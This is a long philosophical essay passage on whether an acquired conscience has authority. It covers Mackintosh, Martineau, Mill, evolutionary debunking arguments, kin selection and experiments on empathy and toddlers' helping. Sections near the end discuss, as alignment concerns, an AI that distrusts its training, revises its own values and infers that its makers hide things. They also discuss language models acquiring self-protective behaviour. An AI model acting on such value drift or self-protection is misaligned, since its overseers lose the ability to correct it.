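Sir James Mackintosh, whom James Mill attacked, thought that conscience keeps its authority whatever its history. He agreed with Hartley that association forms our affections and moral feelings. But he held, much as John Stuart Mill later did, that a feeling which began in personal pleasure can become entirely disinterested.

Mackintosh traced the authority of conscience to its objects. Hunger is directed at food and ambition at fame, but the desires and aversions that make up conscience are directed at our own choices and dispositions. Conscience can therefore come between any other motive and its object. When Nora wants to keep the train, her conscience can make her averse to choosing to keep it. No other motive can come between her conscience and her will in the same way. If he is right, conscience has this position however it was formed.

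He also tried to explain why a conscience with this history approves of what makes people happy. He thought it forms out of several feelings, including pleasure in kind acts and anger at people who frustrate our wish for others to be happy. That anger becomes a sense of justice once it is no longer directed at particular people. Courage and prudence contribute too. Since each of these benefits some part of mankind, he concluded that conscience as a whole must favour the general happiness.

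That conclusion is too quick, because a feeling that benefits some people may do greater harm to others, as loyalty to a gang does. His account of the position of conscience is better, but it explains only how conscience can judge all our other motives, not whether it judges them well.

### Martineau on disguised pressure

Intuitionists, who held that we know basic moral truths directly, thought that a conscience built up by association could have no real authority. James Martineau, a Unitarian minister, argued this in *Types of Ethical Theory* against the account James Mill gave in *A Fragment on Mackintosh*. On James Mill's theory, people use praise and blame to get others to do useful things they would not otherwise do. Each person also joins in blaming others, so when he does what he would blame in them, he blames himself. Martineau wrote that remorse is then "a personal loan, for private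 use, of the public sentiment".

Martineau thought that social pressure does not become a duty when we start applying it to ourselves. In his view, the rules that social opinion sets would only be instructions for producing happiness, with no more moral authority than the recipes in a cookery book.

He added that approval is a judgment of what someone has already done, whereas James Mill treated it as a way to encourage more of the same. He said that explaining punishment as merely useful pain is like reasoning that, because medicine is bitter and cures, any bitter drink will cure. He thought punishment reforms people only when it is just.

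He also doubted that the pressure would work. He thought that members of a selfish family may watch one another closely and force one another to be useful, but that whoever gives in resents the task and stops as soon as he can. He thought selfish people wouldn't applaud a benefactor either, because anyone who praises generosity commits himself to being generous in turn. Here Martineau assumed that giving burdens the giver as much as it benefits the recipient, which is often false. Someone who pulls a child out of a pond may suffer nothing worse than wet shoes, so even selfish people could gain from a general practice of rescue. Martineau also gave no evidence for his description of the selfish family, and it bears on whether moral training succeeds, not on whether its results have authority.

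Martineau himself thought that only something higher than ourselves can bind us. He imagined a man who is the only conscious being in a universe without God. Such a man could be foolish, for example by choosing a smaller pleasure over a larger one, but he could not do wrong. An obligation, he argued, needs someone who owes and someone who is owed, and one person cannot be both. If the man felt a duty, he would be deluded. Martineau concluded that our own sense of duty makes us aware of another person above us, who is God. He thought we should trust conscience about this just as we trust our senses about the world outside us.

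The example of the solitary man is a problem for Martineau, because the man might feel a duty just as we do and yet be mistaken. The feeling alone therefore cannot prove that anything higher exists. We trust our senses until we find a reason to doubt them, and an explanation of how training could produce the feeling without any higher authority seems to be such a reason.

Martineau also argued that if we had made the moral law ourselves, we could repeal it, but that we cannot make treachery right by deciding that it is. But Nora did not create her conscience by a decision, so we should not expect her to be able to abolish it by one. His criticism of James Mill is more convincing than his alternative, since public pressure may explain why Nora feels bound without showing that she is.

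### Mill's reply and his admission

John Stuart Mill replied to the intuitionists that acquired moral feelings are no less natural than speech or farming. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks only inborn feelings are really ours, but it gives Nora no reason to trust her feelings. Mill did not think that being natural could provide one. In "Nature", he concludes that conformity to nature has "no connection whatever with right and wrong". He thought that even if some people are born with a love of cruelty or domination, we should not indulge it.

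In *Utilitarianism*, Mill considered the worry that someone who thinks conscience is "only a feeling in my own mind" will try to get rid of it when it becomes inconvenient. He replied that belief in a higher source gives little protection. Moralists of every school complain that people easily silence their consciences, and people who have never heard of utilitarianism ask whether they need obey theirs just as often as utilitarians do. Mill thought the strength of the feeling restrains a person, whatever that person believes about its source.

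That may be true, although a person's beliefs about the source could strengthen or weaken the feeling over time. But it doesn't answer Nora, who knows that something restrains her and wants to know whether it should.

Mill also gave a good reason to be suspicious of a conscience produced by training. He admitted that early impressions, with enough outside reward and punishment, can cultivate the moral faculty "in almost any direction". He wrote that such training could give the authority of conscience to almost anything, however absurd or harmful.

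### The same training for honesty and for obedience to a gang

Sam's teacher praises him when he owns up to breaking a window and is visibly disappointed when he lies. She tells him stories about people who told the truth when it was hard. Leo, who is the same age, spends his evenings with a gang. The gang's leader praises him when he delivers a package without asking what is in it, and ignores him for a week when he refuses. The leader also tells him stories about members who never talked to the police.

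At first both boys only want approval. By sixteen each feels sick at the thought of breaking his rule, even if nobody would ever know. Leo would go to prison rather than give the police a name, so his loyalty may be as unselfish as Sam's honesty.

The strength of Sam's feeling is no evidence that honesty is right, since the same method would have made him feel just as strongly about obeying the gang. Mackintosh's account gives no reason to trust Sam's conscience more than Leo's. Leo is ashamed of even wanting to talk to the police, so his conscience judges his will as thoroughly as Sam's does. Leo also feels bound, as Sam does, by something above him that he did not invent, which is how Martineau thought we recognise a real duty.

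However, Sam can find reasons to be honest besides the feeling. People make plans based on what he tells them, and his lies can hurt them. If Leo finds out what the packages do to their recipients, he will have a reason to stop delivering them.

It also matters why each trainer taught what they did. If Sam's teacher had discovered that owning up usually made everyone worse off, she might have taught him something else. The gang leader would have taught Leo whatever kept the gang out of prison. Training can therefore pass on a teacher's good judgement, even though the same method can pass on almost anything. Nora's parents are somewhere in between, since they wanted a quiet house but presumably wouldn't have praised her for locking the boy in a cupboard.

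This comparison assumes that harm to people counts against what the gang does. We cannot get that standard from the history of either boy's training. Mill argues similarly in "Nature" that the character of the best-educated people could not serve as our standard of conduct, because it is the result of training, and whoever chose that training rationally must have used "a standard already chosen". The history of the boys' training can explain how Sam became honest and Leo became obedient, but we need a separate standard to judge which of them was well taught.

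For Mill that standard was the general happiness, which his father had trained him to care about, so we can ask the same question about his standard that Nora asks about hers. His remark in "Nature" shows that we need arguments for a standard besides the story of how we came to hold it. It does not show that anybody holds a standard without having acquired it somewhere.

He made a similar objection to people who look for God's intentions in human instincts. Some instincts are bad, so these people have to choose which ones God meant us to follow, and they can choose sensibly only if they already know what is good.

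### Evolutionary debunking

Mill's remark applies to training that somebody chose rationally. Natural selection worked without anyone choosing what it favoured and without any standard of right and wrong. Early critics saw a difficulty here. In his discussion of Darwin and Herbert Spencer, Martineau argued that no habit, however long it persists, can turn usefulness into moral obligation. The Spectator judged in 1885 that perhaps nothing else in his book was as powerful as this discussion.

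The modern version is called the *evolutionary debunking argument*, and its conclusion is about what we are justified in believing. Dale and Saad present it as follows.

1. Natural selection strongly influenced some or all of our values.
2. Natural selection does not track moral truth.
3. Therefore those values are unjustified.

Ancestors who felt that they must feed their children probably left more descendants than those who didn't, whether or not such a duty existed. How far selection produced concern for others is an empirical question. The philosopher Sharon Street argued in 2006 that we have no reason to think that knowing moral truths would have helped anyone to reproduce, so our values are extremely unlikely to match them. Joyce argued in the same year that our moral values come from an inborn capacity that evolved because it made people cooperate. If so, we can explain these values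 without supposing that any moral truths exist, and Joyce concluded that we are not justified in holding those values.

Some versions of this argument attack only particular values. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, for example, argue that evolutionary explanations undercut egoistic values but not universal benevolence. If so, Nora has more reason to doubt her preference for herself than her concern for others. But people must also acquire universal benevolence somehow. If they learn it through praise, their feeling for it is no better evidence than Leo's feeling for the gang, and they need other grounds for it.

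Some critics reply that selection also shaped our ability to see and reason, so the same argument might seem to undermine almost everything we believe, including the theory of evolution. A debunker can answer that ancestors who could see cliffs were more likely to survive. The cliffs therefore help explain why we can see them, whereas moral facts do not seem to explain our values in this way. This answer works less well for abstract beliefs, and the debunking argument itself rests on abstract beliefs about evidence and justification.

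Another reply is that when an argument threatens a very large part of what we believe, it may be more reasonable to reject the argument than to accept its conclusion. Most of us are surer that torturing a child for fun is wrong than we are of any premise about what natural selection tracks. This is a good reason to resist an argument against all values, but it does little to protect a single value, such as the desire for revenge.

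Other philosophers, such as David Enoch, look for a *third factor* that explains both why we hold a moral belief and why it is true. If survival is usually good, then because selection favours creatures that value their survival, they will tend to value something good, even though its goodness played no part in selection. The obvious objection is that this assumes survival is good, which is one of the beliefs in dispute. As with Sam's teacher, we can call the process reliable only if we already assume some standard of what is good.

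Street's own response was *constructivism*, the view that moral facts are whatever a certain procedure of reflection would produce from people's actual moral attitudes. The rules of etiquette depend on our attitudes, so the history of table manners gives us no reason to think our beliefs about etiquette are mistaken. If morality is similar, natural selection could hardly have led us away from the moral facts, since those facts depend on the attitudes it gave us.

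The drawback is that a constructivist who starts from each person's own attitudes would have to say that Leo ought to obey the gang if he still endorsed obedience after full and careful reflection. Dale and Saad also doubt that constructivism is safe from debunking, since evolution might have misled us about whether moral facts depend on our attitudes. Even if constructivism is true, facts about evolution could count against a particular moral belief. Suppose someone believes that wasting food is always wrong, but would give this up on reflection if she learned why people evolved to feel that way. The constructivist would then have to say that her belief is false.

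### Which human values to give an AI

Dale and Saad argue that anyone deciding which values an artificial intelligence should act on must consider debunking arguments, whether or not those arguments are sound. They reason that even a fairly plausible argument against a value should make us less confident in it, and that a capable AI might change its values in response to a bad argument.

Building a system that does what people want doesn't avoid the problem, because people want different things and the engineer has to decide whose preferences count and how to combine them. If people are biased against digital minds only because our ancestors never had the chance to cooperate with any, a decision to ignore the preferences of such minds might rest on a debunked belief. The choice of a fair voting procedure is also open to question if our ideas of fairness evolved because they helped groups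 to cooperate. And if people want their values to take account of the best evidence, including evidence about where those values came from, a system that follows their wishes will have to consider that evidence.

This argument is strong when a system can affect many people, because an engineer who ignores the problem still chooses some values over others. It is weaker for a program that only arranges one person's appointments. Dale and Saad allow that there may be nothing wrong with following a user's preferences when the system can significantly affect only that user.

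They also expect that an AI open to debunking arguments may apply them to itself. It would know that people had helped to select its values, and that people often influence others' values with little regard for truth. Dale and Saad compare this to parental, political or religious training that backfires, often because the trainee comes to think that she knows better than the trainer, or that the trainer tried to influence her values unduly. An AI that distrusted its training for such reasons would be partly right. The same method might have made it deceitful if its trainers had rewarded deceit, so its being trained to value honesty is no evidence that honesty is good. But it would commit the genetic fallacy if it concluded from this that honesty is not good. It could look for other reasons to be honest, as Sam can.

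Dale and Saad do not think developers could solve the problem by keeping such arguments from an AI. A capable system would probably work them out, and it might infer from the gap in its information that its makers had something to hide. Dale and Saad would rather have an AI change its values too little than too much, since one mistaken change in a powerful system could be catastrophic. They also want human overseers to be able to correct the AI.

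Their own proposal is a parliament of AIs with different outlooks, which can act only when a large share of its members agree. They sketch a test with three copies of the language model GPT-4, trained to respond as a utilitarian, a believer in moral duties and a defender of common-sense morality. The experimenters would give them invented evidence that people think early death is bad only because of evolution, and have them vote on whether to kill a person, who is in fact imaginary, to gain a slightly larger budget. A single vote against would stop the killing.

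Dale and Saad offer this as an illustration and report no results. Three copies of one model have learned from the same text, so an argument that misleads one could mislead them all, whatever outlook each has been trained to express. Dale and Saad also suggest using members with different designs and training data, which would be less likely to make the same mistake.

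## Evolutionary arguments: inherited or learned concern

The associationists explained Nora's kindness by what had happened to her since birth. Charles Darwin, in *The Descent of Man*, objected that such explanations leave out what people inherit. Other social animals have social feelings by instinct, and he saw no reason why people should not. He thought it "extremely improbable" that each person acquires the moral sense during their own lifetime. He hesitated to disagree with a thinker as profound as Mill, but he expected later readers to see the neglect of inherited mental qualities as a most serious blemish in Mill's work.

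### What Darwin's objection refutes

Much of Darwin's evidence was stories about animals. At the Zoological Gardens, a fierce baboon attacked a keeper. A little American monkey in the same compartment was terrified of the baboon but fond of the keeper, and it screamed and bit the baboon until the keeper escaped. In Utah, a traveller found an old pelican that was completely blind but very fat, so other pelicans had presumably been feeding it. Darwin thought such cases were too rare to have produced a special instinct, and attributed them to sympathy. He also reported that animals sometimes gore a wounded companion to death.

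An associationist could answer that the monkey had learned to connect the keeper with food. The stories are harder to explain for anyone who thinks that helping others takes a moral education, because the pelicans helped without having been praised for it.

Darwin thought that a conscience requires not only instinct but also the ability to remember past actions and compare motives. Suppose Nora keeps the train and the boy cries. Her wish for the train is strong but soon satisfied, and by bedtime she can hardly recall it. She still feels for the boy, so she regrets what she did. Once people can speak, they can tell one another how they want everyone to behave, and habit makes each person readier to comply. But Darwin held that we care about praise and blame only because we already have some sympathy with other people. If he was right, Nora's love of praise at four was not a purely selfish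 starting point.

Darwin's son William thought that Mill was "rather in a muddle" about this. The politician John Morley disagreed in an 1871 letter to Darwin, reproduced by the Darwin Correspondence Project. He pointed out that Mill had accepted that the moral faculty could arise by itself to a small degree, and asked Darwin whether he needed more than that.

Morley was nearly right. Darwin's objection is serious for Gay and James Mill, who allowed no inborn sympathy. John Stuart Mill allowed some, and had accepted Bain's correction of his father on this point. He and Darwin differ mainly about how much of our concern is inborn, and stories about pelicans cannot settle that. Darwin also attributed a good deal to learning. He thought that reason, instruction and example had extended people's sympathies from their own tribe to strangers. He also thought that virtuous habits might become hereditary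 after several generations, an idea biologists have since largely abandoned.

Darwin also doubted that sympathy moves us only to relieve our own distress. The sight of anyone in pain should remind us of our own pains, yet we sympathise far more with people we love than with people we don't care about. James Mill had already explained this difference by saying that we attend more closely to the people we love. Darwin had a better argument against the view that pleasure and pain lie behind everything we do. A caged squirrel pats nuts it cannot eat, as if to bury them. Darwin thought it unlikely that the squirrel does this for pleasure, but the behaviour isn't an example of concern for others either.

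### Selfish genes

In biology, *evolutionary altruism* is behaviour that reduces an organism's own reproduction and increases another's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* explains that only these consequences count, not motives, and that some of the most interesting examples are insects, which presumably have no conscious thoughts. *Psychological altruism* is what this discussion has called concern for others. Stephen Stich points out in *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture* (2006) that neither kind of altruism implies the other. A plant could be an evolutionary altruist without wanting anything. A mother who wants her baby to be well for its own sake is a psychological altruist, even though caring for the baby is how she passes on her genes.

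Evolutionary altruism looks as if it should die out, because animals that help others leave fewer young of their own. The biologist William Hamilton explained how it can spread among relatives. Jonathan Birch, in *Relatedness and altruism*, states Hamilton's rule as follows: natural selection favours the genes for a social behaviour if and only if

*rb* > *c*

where *b* is the benefit to the recipient, *c* is the cost to the helper, and *r* is how closely the two are related.

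Suppose a bird gives up two chicks of her own to help her full sister raise five more than the sister could have raised alone. Full sisters have an *r* of ½, so *rb* is 2.5, more than the cost of 2, and genes for helping spread. If the sister could raise only three more, *rb* would be 1.5 and the genes would not spread. A cousin has an *r* of ⅛, so the cousin would have to raise more than sixteen extra chicks for the genes to spread. Birch acknowledges that the rule has come under attack and that it can look too simple to be true.

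The bird's genes gain from what she does, but this doesn't show whether her motive is selfish. Calling a gene selfish only means that it spreads when its effects lead to more copies of it, and one such effect could be a bird that wants her sister's chicks to live. The gene might spread just as well by making her miserable whenever she hears hungry chicks, so that she feeds them for her own relief. Its spread depends on her behavior, so natural selection favors one motive over the other only if they lead her to behave differently.

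### Whether a loving parent is more reliable

The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson argued in *Unto Others* (1998) that parents' motives for caring about their children affect how they behave. They compared a parent who wants the child to do well for its own sake with one who wants only pleasure and freedom from pain, but who feels bad when the child does badly. They saw no reason to think that either mechanism was less likely to arise or used more energy. But they thought the first would produce parental care more reliably, and parents who provide care less reliably run a greater risk of having no grandchildren.

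Suppose Nora's father hears her choking. If he wants her to be well for her own sake, he has to notice that she is in trouble and then act on his desire. If he wants only to escape distress, he has to notice, feel distressed enough, expect that helping her will end the distress, and then act. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that each step works 95 times in 100, independently of the others. A father with only the first motive helps in about 90 emergencies out of 100 (0.95²), and one with only the second helps in about 81 (0.95⁴). A father with both motives can still help when one fails, and does so in about 94 emergencies overall. Sober and Wilson therefore expected parents to have both.

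The gap depends on how reliably the two extra steps work, though. If they worked 999 times in 1,000, the second father would also help in about 90 emergencies.

Stich supports the idea that distress could be this dependable by comparing it to fear, which also motivates people indirectly. Natural selection could have produced a plain desire to take precautions, but it produced fear instead, and made a tiger far more frightening than the prospect of a stubbed toe. Sober and Wilson also argued that a parent's distress must outweigh rival pleasures, such as chocolate ice cream, and that this would be tricky to engineer. Stich credits the philosopher Edouard Machery with the reply that an altruistic parent has other ultimate desires too, which the desire for the child's welfare must usually outweigh. Having both motives would provide a backup, but backup systems have drawbacks, and people have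 only one heart and one liver.

Sober and Wilson's best argument relies on the fact that people learn from experience. A father walks up and down all night with a screaming baby and feels worse by morning. If he only wanted to feel better, he should conclude that looking after the baby doesn't work and do less of it the next night. A father who wants the baby to be well wouldn't have this reason to do less.

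Stich calls this argument powerful and original, but he thinks the hedonist can answer it. Some of the mind's belief-like states hardly change in response to evidence. For example, people follow the grammar of their language even when they have mistaken theories about it. If the expectation that helping will bring relief is equally fixed, the father will keep helping however many bad nights he has. His desire to help is still instrumental, since he has it only because he expects relief.

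A fixed expectation protects the hedonistic father from learning that helping fails to relieve him, but it may not protect him from learning that earplugs do. To rule out earplugs, he would need a fixed expectation that he will feel bad unless he does what is best for the baby. A fixed expectation that helping will end his distress would not be enough, so natural selection would have had to produce the first kind. That is possible, and Stich claims only that Sober and Wilson's argument does not rule out the hedonistic parent.

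Even if their argument succeeded, it would show only that parents care about their own children. The father in Mill's example, who would ruin a stranger for his daughter's sake, could be such a parent. Stich (2016), in *Why there might not be an evolutionary explanation for psychological altruism*, later argued that even if people in some or all societies are psychological altruists, evolution alone may not explain why.

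### How costly norms might spread

The economist Herbert Gintis (2003), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Altruism*, built a mathematical model in which people inherit the capacity to internalise norms but learn the particular norms. He uses "internal norm" to mean a pattern of behaviour that shame, guilt and loss of self-esteem help to enforce, alongside any outside rewards and punishments.

In the model, a gene has two versions, and only people with at least one copy of the first can internalise norms. This capacity reduces a person's fitness, roughly her expected number of surviving children, by a fraction *u*. But it lets her internalise a norm that benefits her, such as good hygiene, which multiplies her fitness by 1 + *t*. Gintis's simulations used *u* = 0.05 and *t* = 0.3. If someone without the capacity has a fitness of 1, a person with the capacity and the useful norm has 0.95 × 1.3,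 or 1.235.

The same gene lets her internalise a norm that helps her group but reduces her own fitness, such as telling the truth when a lie would benefit her. The size of the reduction is given by *s*. If *s* is 0.05, her fitness falls to about 1.17, which is still above 1, so on balance she gains from being able to internalise norms. Gintis describes the norm that reduces her fitness as hitchhiking on the useful ones, an idea he took from Herbert Simon.

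She would do better still with hygiene alone, so the costly norm needs something to keep it going. In the model, it survives because children also learn from people outside the family, through gossip, rituals and schools. Suppose nearly everyone is truthful. People without the norm leave 1/(1 − *s*) times as many children as the rest, but a fraction *γ* of the children who did not learn it at home learn it elsewhere. Each generation therefore multiplies the share of people without the norm by

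(1 − *γ*)/(1 − *s*)

and this share shrinks whenever *γ* is greater than *s*. If *γ* is 0.3 and *s* is 0.05, it falls by about a quarter in each generation.

People also copy those who are doing well, which works against costly norms. Gintis represented the strength of this copying by *α* and found that the costly norm can last if *α* is less than (*γ* − *s*)/(1 − *γ*), or about 0.36 with the same numbers.

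Gintis argues that it would be hard for a further gene to evolve that let people take in useful norms and reject harmful ones, because nothing marks which norms are which. Children learn hygiene and honesty from the same people, and if a gene blocked one harmful norm, they could still adopt others. This is plausible for young children, though adults often notice which rules work against their interests.

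Gintis's model is better at explaining how the capacity lasts than how it began. If internalisers are rare, most of them have children with someone who lacks both the gene and the norm, and on average only about one child in four gets both. Their numbers then grow only if (1 + *t*)(1 − *u*) is more than 2, or if something else helps, such as a strong tendency for similar people to pair up. With Gintis's values the product is only 1.235, so rare internalisers would need such help to spread.

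Nothing in the model so far ensures that the costly norm is a good one. Leo's loyalty to the gang could hitchhike just as easily as Sam's honesty. Gintis addressed this by simulating 256 groups of 100 people. He gave each group its own costly norm, chosen at random from a range running from very harmful to very helpful. Groups with helpful norms grew faster. In each round, typically 5% of people moved to a neighbouring group. At first about a tenth of the people followed a costly norm. By the end more than 85% did, and no group with a harmful norm survived.

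However, he counted only a norm's effect on the group that held it, so a norm of raiding the neighbours would do well in such a simulation, as would honesty among members. The best norms could also roughly double everyone's fitness, while following a norm initially lowered each follower's fitness by at most a tenth.

Gintis writes that people follow internal norms because they value the behaviour for its own sake. His equations cover only what people do and how many children they have, so the equations would be the same if everyone told the truth just to avoid guilt. Valuing truthfulness for its own sake, like Mill's love of virtue, is also not yet concern for anyone. In *Gene–culture coevolution and the nature of human sociality*, Gintis (2011) attributes people's regard for others and their capacity to empathise to the interaction of genes and culture. His earlier model supports the weaker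 claim that this interaction could have made people follow norms even at some disadvantage to themselves.

### Agents that did not evolve

Some people who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want, argue that artificial agents differ from us because they lack our evolutionary history. Human moral feelings helped our ancestors cooperate with other people, who had interests of their own and whom nobody could redesign. An artificial agent does not reproduce or compete to leave descendants. It is more like a beaver's dam, which natural selection shapes only through its effects on beavers. We therefore have no evolutionary reason to expect either sympathy or self-interest from it. Natural selection would not produce an animal wholly devoted to an unrelated species, because that animal would leave fewer young than its rivals, but an engineer might be able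 to build such a machine. If so, concern for people would not have to grow out of self-interest.

The argument is less secure for language models because they learn from text that evolved beings wrote. A model can pick up both kindness and self-protective behaviour from that text. The argument's proponents accept this and conclude that developers must find a way to train out the self-protection.

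They also think it is a mistake to give moral weight to such an agent, because our sense of fairness evolved for dealing with beings we cannot simply design to serve us. Critics reply that suffering matters regardless of the sufferer's history. The critics' argument is stronger, because what a feeling evolved to do does not determine who deserves it.

Another objection is that copying human values into a machine would not make it safe, because those values include ambition, a taste for dominance and favouritism towards one's own group. The defenders answer that the machine should serve the values most people share, without acquiring a self-interest of its own. One critic suggests that training resembles selective breeding more than natural selection, which is encouraging because a breeder can choose the most helpful animals in every generation. But breeders have to choose by behaviour, so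 they would keep both a dog that guards a child because it is fond of her and one that guards her equally well for biscuits. A developer who keeps whichever model behaves most helpfully has the same problem.

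## Experiments on the motives of adults and children

A breeder who picks the most helpful dog can't tell whether it helps because it is fond of the child or because it wants biscuits. An experimenter can learn more by changing the situation so that the two motives should lead to different behaviour. Psychologists have done this with adults to find out whether anyone is really concerned for others. They have also studied babies and toddlers, partly to find out whether helping begins before parents have had much chance to teach it.

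### When it is easy to walk away

Sidgwick observed that the easiest way to escape the pain of sympathy is often to think about something else. Around 1980 the psychologist Daniel Batson based a series of experiments on a similar idea. He was testing egoism, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, was arguably the dominant view of human motivation in the social sciences for much of the twentieth century.

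Suppose Nora is now a student, and the sight of a stranger in pain upsets her. If she only wants to stop feeling upset, she can either help the stranger or leave, so we would expect her to help less often when leaving is easy. If she wants the stranger's pain to stop, leaving won't achieve that, so an easy exit should make little difference to how often she helps. In-Mind's *Altruism* explains Batson's design in much the same way.

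The best-known version is *Is Empathic Emotion a Source of Altruistic Motivation?*, which Batson and four colleagues published in 1981. In it, 44 women studying psychology watched another young woman, Elaine, on what they took to be live television. Elaine was getting electric shocks while she worked on a memory task, and she plainly found them hard to bear. She explained that a horse had once thrown her onto an electric fence. The experimenter then asked the student whether she would take Elaine's place. (Elaine was an actress on videotape, and nobody received any shocks.)

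Half the students had to watch only the first two trials, so they could leave if they refused to take the shocks for Elaine. The others would have to keep watching her suffer if they refused. Each student had also seen a questionnaire, supposedly filled in by Elaine, with answers either very like or very unlike their own. Batson expected the students to feel more for Elaine when she seemed similar to them. The table shows how many students in each of the four groups of eleven offered to take the shocks.

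| | Easy to leave | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine seemed different | 2 of 11 (18%) | 7 of 11 (64%) |
| Elaine seemed similar | 10 of 11 (91%) | 9 of 11 (82%) |

As an egoist would predict, most of the students who thought Elaine was different from them helped if they would otherwise have had to watch, and most left if they could. But nearly all the students who thought she was like them offered to help, even when they were free to go.

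Eleven people is a small group, and the two figures in the bottom row differ by a single student, so this experiment alone can't rule out a modest effect of easy escape. But according to In-Mind, more than half a dozen experiments have used the same logic, with consistent results. Batson concluded that *empathic concern*, his term for feelings such as sympathy and compassion for someone in need, produces a desire for that person's good. He called this the empathy-altruism hypothesis. He did not claim that all help comes from such concern, and the top row suggests that a good deal of it doesn't. Batson and Shaw's *Evidence for Altruism* (1991) argues for several kinds of motive behind helping.

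### Other explanations of the help

Leaving the room would not help Nora much if she expected to lie awake thinking about Elaine, as Lincoln expected to think about the piglets. To address this, researchers in two later experiments told some people that a training session would soon erase their memory of the person in need. People who felt strong empathy helped more than others did even when they expected to forget.

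Nora might also worry about what other people would think of her. Batson's group made sure that nobody would know if a participant refused, and people with more empathy still offered more help. The group tested guilt by giving participants a good excuse to refuse, such as evidence that most people asked earlier had said no. Cialdini, Brown and colleagues (1997), who disagreed with Batson, acknowledged that his data counted against distress, disapproval, guilt and shame as explanations.

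People might also help for the pleasure of having helped. If so, they should be disappointed when the problem goes away without them. In a 1988 study, Batson's group found that people who felt empathy were about as pleased when the other person's trouble ended by some other means as when they ended it themselves. The study tested something close to whether Nora would be just as content if another child gave the boy a train.

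Robert Cialdini first objected that empathy makes people sad and that they help to cheer themselves up. In 1987 he and his colleagues reported that people who felt empathy were less helpful if they had just received money or praise, which should already have lifted their mood. They were also less helpful if they believed a drug would keep their mood from changing for a while, so that helping could not improve it. Other researchers repeated the drug experiment and found no significant drop in helping. Batson's group told people they were about to watch a film that would cheer them up anyway, and those who felt strong empathy helped just as often. The sadness explanation therefore has some support, but less than its rival.

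### Whether empathy merges self and other

Cialdini later proposed that when we feel for people, we see more of ourselves in them, so that helping them is partly helping ourselves. He and his colleagues asked students to imagine a person in trouble, such as someone who had just lost their home. The person ranged from a near stranger to a close relative, depending on the student's group. The students said how much they would do to help and how they would feel. They also indicated how close they were to the person, partly by choosing among pairs of circles that overlapped to different degrees. *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship* (1997) reports three studies in which empathic concern no longer predicted willingness to help once the researchers took account of this "oneness".

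The students only said what they would do, and someone who feels at one with her brother usually has other reasons to take him in, including her family's disapproval if she didn't. It is also unclear whether oneness would make the motive selfish. James Mill had already described a father who sees his child almost as another self. If Nora literally couldn't tell the boy from herself, giving him the train would be self-interest, but she would then expect to still have the train afterwards. If oneness only means that she feels a bond with him, that bond may lead her to want him to be happy for his own sake.

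Batson's group replied with experiments in which the person in need was from either the participant's own university or a rival one. Empathy increased helping in both cases, and measures of merging did not explain the increase. Cialdini's side was not persuaded. In *The effects of perspective taking on motivations for helping: Still no evidence for altruism* (2002), Maner, Luce and colleagues used a task like Batson's and measured several non-altruistic motives. Empathic concern predicted helping at first, but not once they controlled for oneness and unpleasant feelings.

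This sort of statistical control has trouble separating things that usually occur together. People tend to feel more concern for those they feel close to, so whichever of the two feelings the questionnaire measures better may appear to explain the whole effect. In 2018, William McAuliffe and colleagues ran a larger experiment of this kind online and fixed their analysis in advance. In their data, empathic concern predicted how supportive people were, but oneness and distress did not. They also found a problem with the standard method of telling one group to imagine how the other person feels and another to stay objective. Experimenters had assumed that the first instruction increases empathy, but it had no clear effect compared with giving no instructions, whereas telling people to stay objective clearly reduced their concern. If that is right, most participants already felt concern without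 being told to imagine the other person's feelings.

On balance, these experiments make it likely that some adults sometimes want another person's good for its own sake, but they don't show where that desire came from. By the time Batson's students met Elaine, they had lived through nearly twenty years of praise, blame, friendship and family life. They might have come to care about a stranger in the way John Gay described, or in some other way. The National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009) presents Batson's view that empathic concern may be a generalised form of the parental instinct, which people extend to others who are not their children. Letting people walk away from Elaine does not test this separate hypothesis.

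### Toddlers who help unprompted

One way to investigate the origin of concern for others is to study young children, who have had less upbringing than adults. In 2006 Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello reported on 24 eighteen-month-old children who watched an adult have small difficulties. For example, he dropped a clothes peg and could not reach it, or walked up to a closed cupboard with his arms full. Twenty-two of the children helped at least once, usually within seconds. They seldom fetched the peg if he had thrown it down on purpose, so they weren't simply bringing him whatever was on the floor.

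Helping of this kind is common and starts early. *Prevalence and characteristics of infants' prosocial helping* reports on a racially and economically mixed group of American infants. More than 80% of the 153 who took part at twelve months helped an experimenter get something she couldn't reach, and helping increased modestly over the following year. According to *The roots of human altruism* (2008), chimpanzees also help others in this practical way without concrete rewards. Human-raised chimpanzees reliably fetched objects but did not help with more complicated problems.

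*Toddlers Help Anonymously* (2016) cites evidence that toddlers help others whether or not anyone watches, encourages or thanks them. It contrasts them in this respect with preschool children and adults. Children of about two will even help an adult who has her back turned and doesn't know anything is wrong.

Warneken and Tomasello, in *Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Altruistic Tendencies in 20-Month-Olds* (2008), argue that fourteen-month-olds have had very few chances to earn rewards for helping, so rewards can't be the only reason they help. This counts against any theory that children start out interested only in themselves and help only for what they get. It is weaker evidence that toddlers are concerned for others, since they might enjoy joining in with an adult or like seeing an action finished. Very young children also have only a limited idea of what another person wants. In one experiment,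 fourteen-month-olds chose the right object when the adult could see it and reach towards it. When she couldn't, two-year-olds worked out what she wanted from her earlier actions, but the younger children did not.

Robert Hepach, Amrisha Vaish and Tomasello tested whether two-year-olds want to be the one who helps. They measured the children's pupils, which widen with arousal, while the children watched an adult who needed something. The pupils shrank about as much when another adult helped as when the child did, but stayed wider when nobody helped. So the children seemed to want the problem solved, and not to care much about getting the credit. This fits concern for the adult, but it also fits a dislike of seeing things left undone.

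The children gave up little to help in these experiments. In a 2010 study, Margarita Svetlova and colleagues compared tasks in which a child only had to hand an adult something with tasks in which the child had to give up something of her own. Even at two and a half, children found the second kind much harder. Nora's train belongs with the second kind, so a child who fetches pegs for strangers may still have a lot to learn about sharing.

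### Babies and the climbing puppet

In a 2007 experiment, Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom studied babies too young to help anyone. The babies watched a wooden shape with eyes try and fail to climb a hill. One character pushed it up from behind and another pushed it back down. The experimenters then offered each baby both characters. Fourteen of the sixteen ten-month-olds and all twelve six-month-olds reached for the helper. The researchers concluded that even before people can talk, they can judge others by how they treat third parties.

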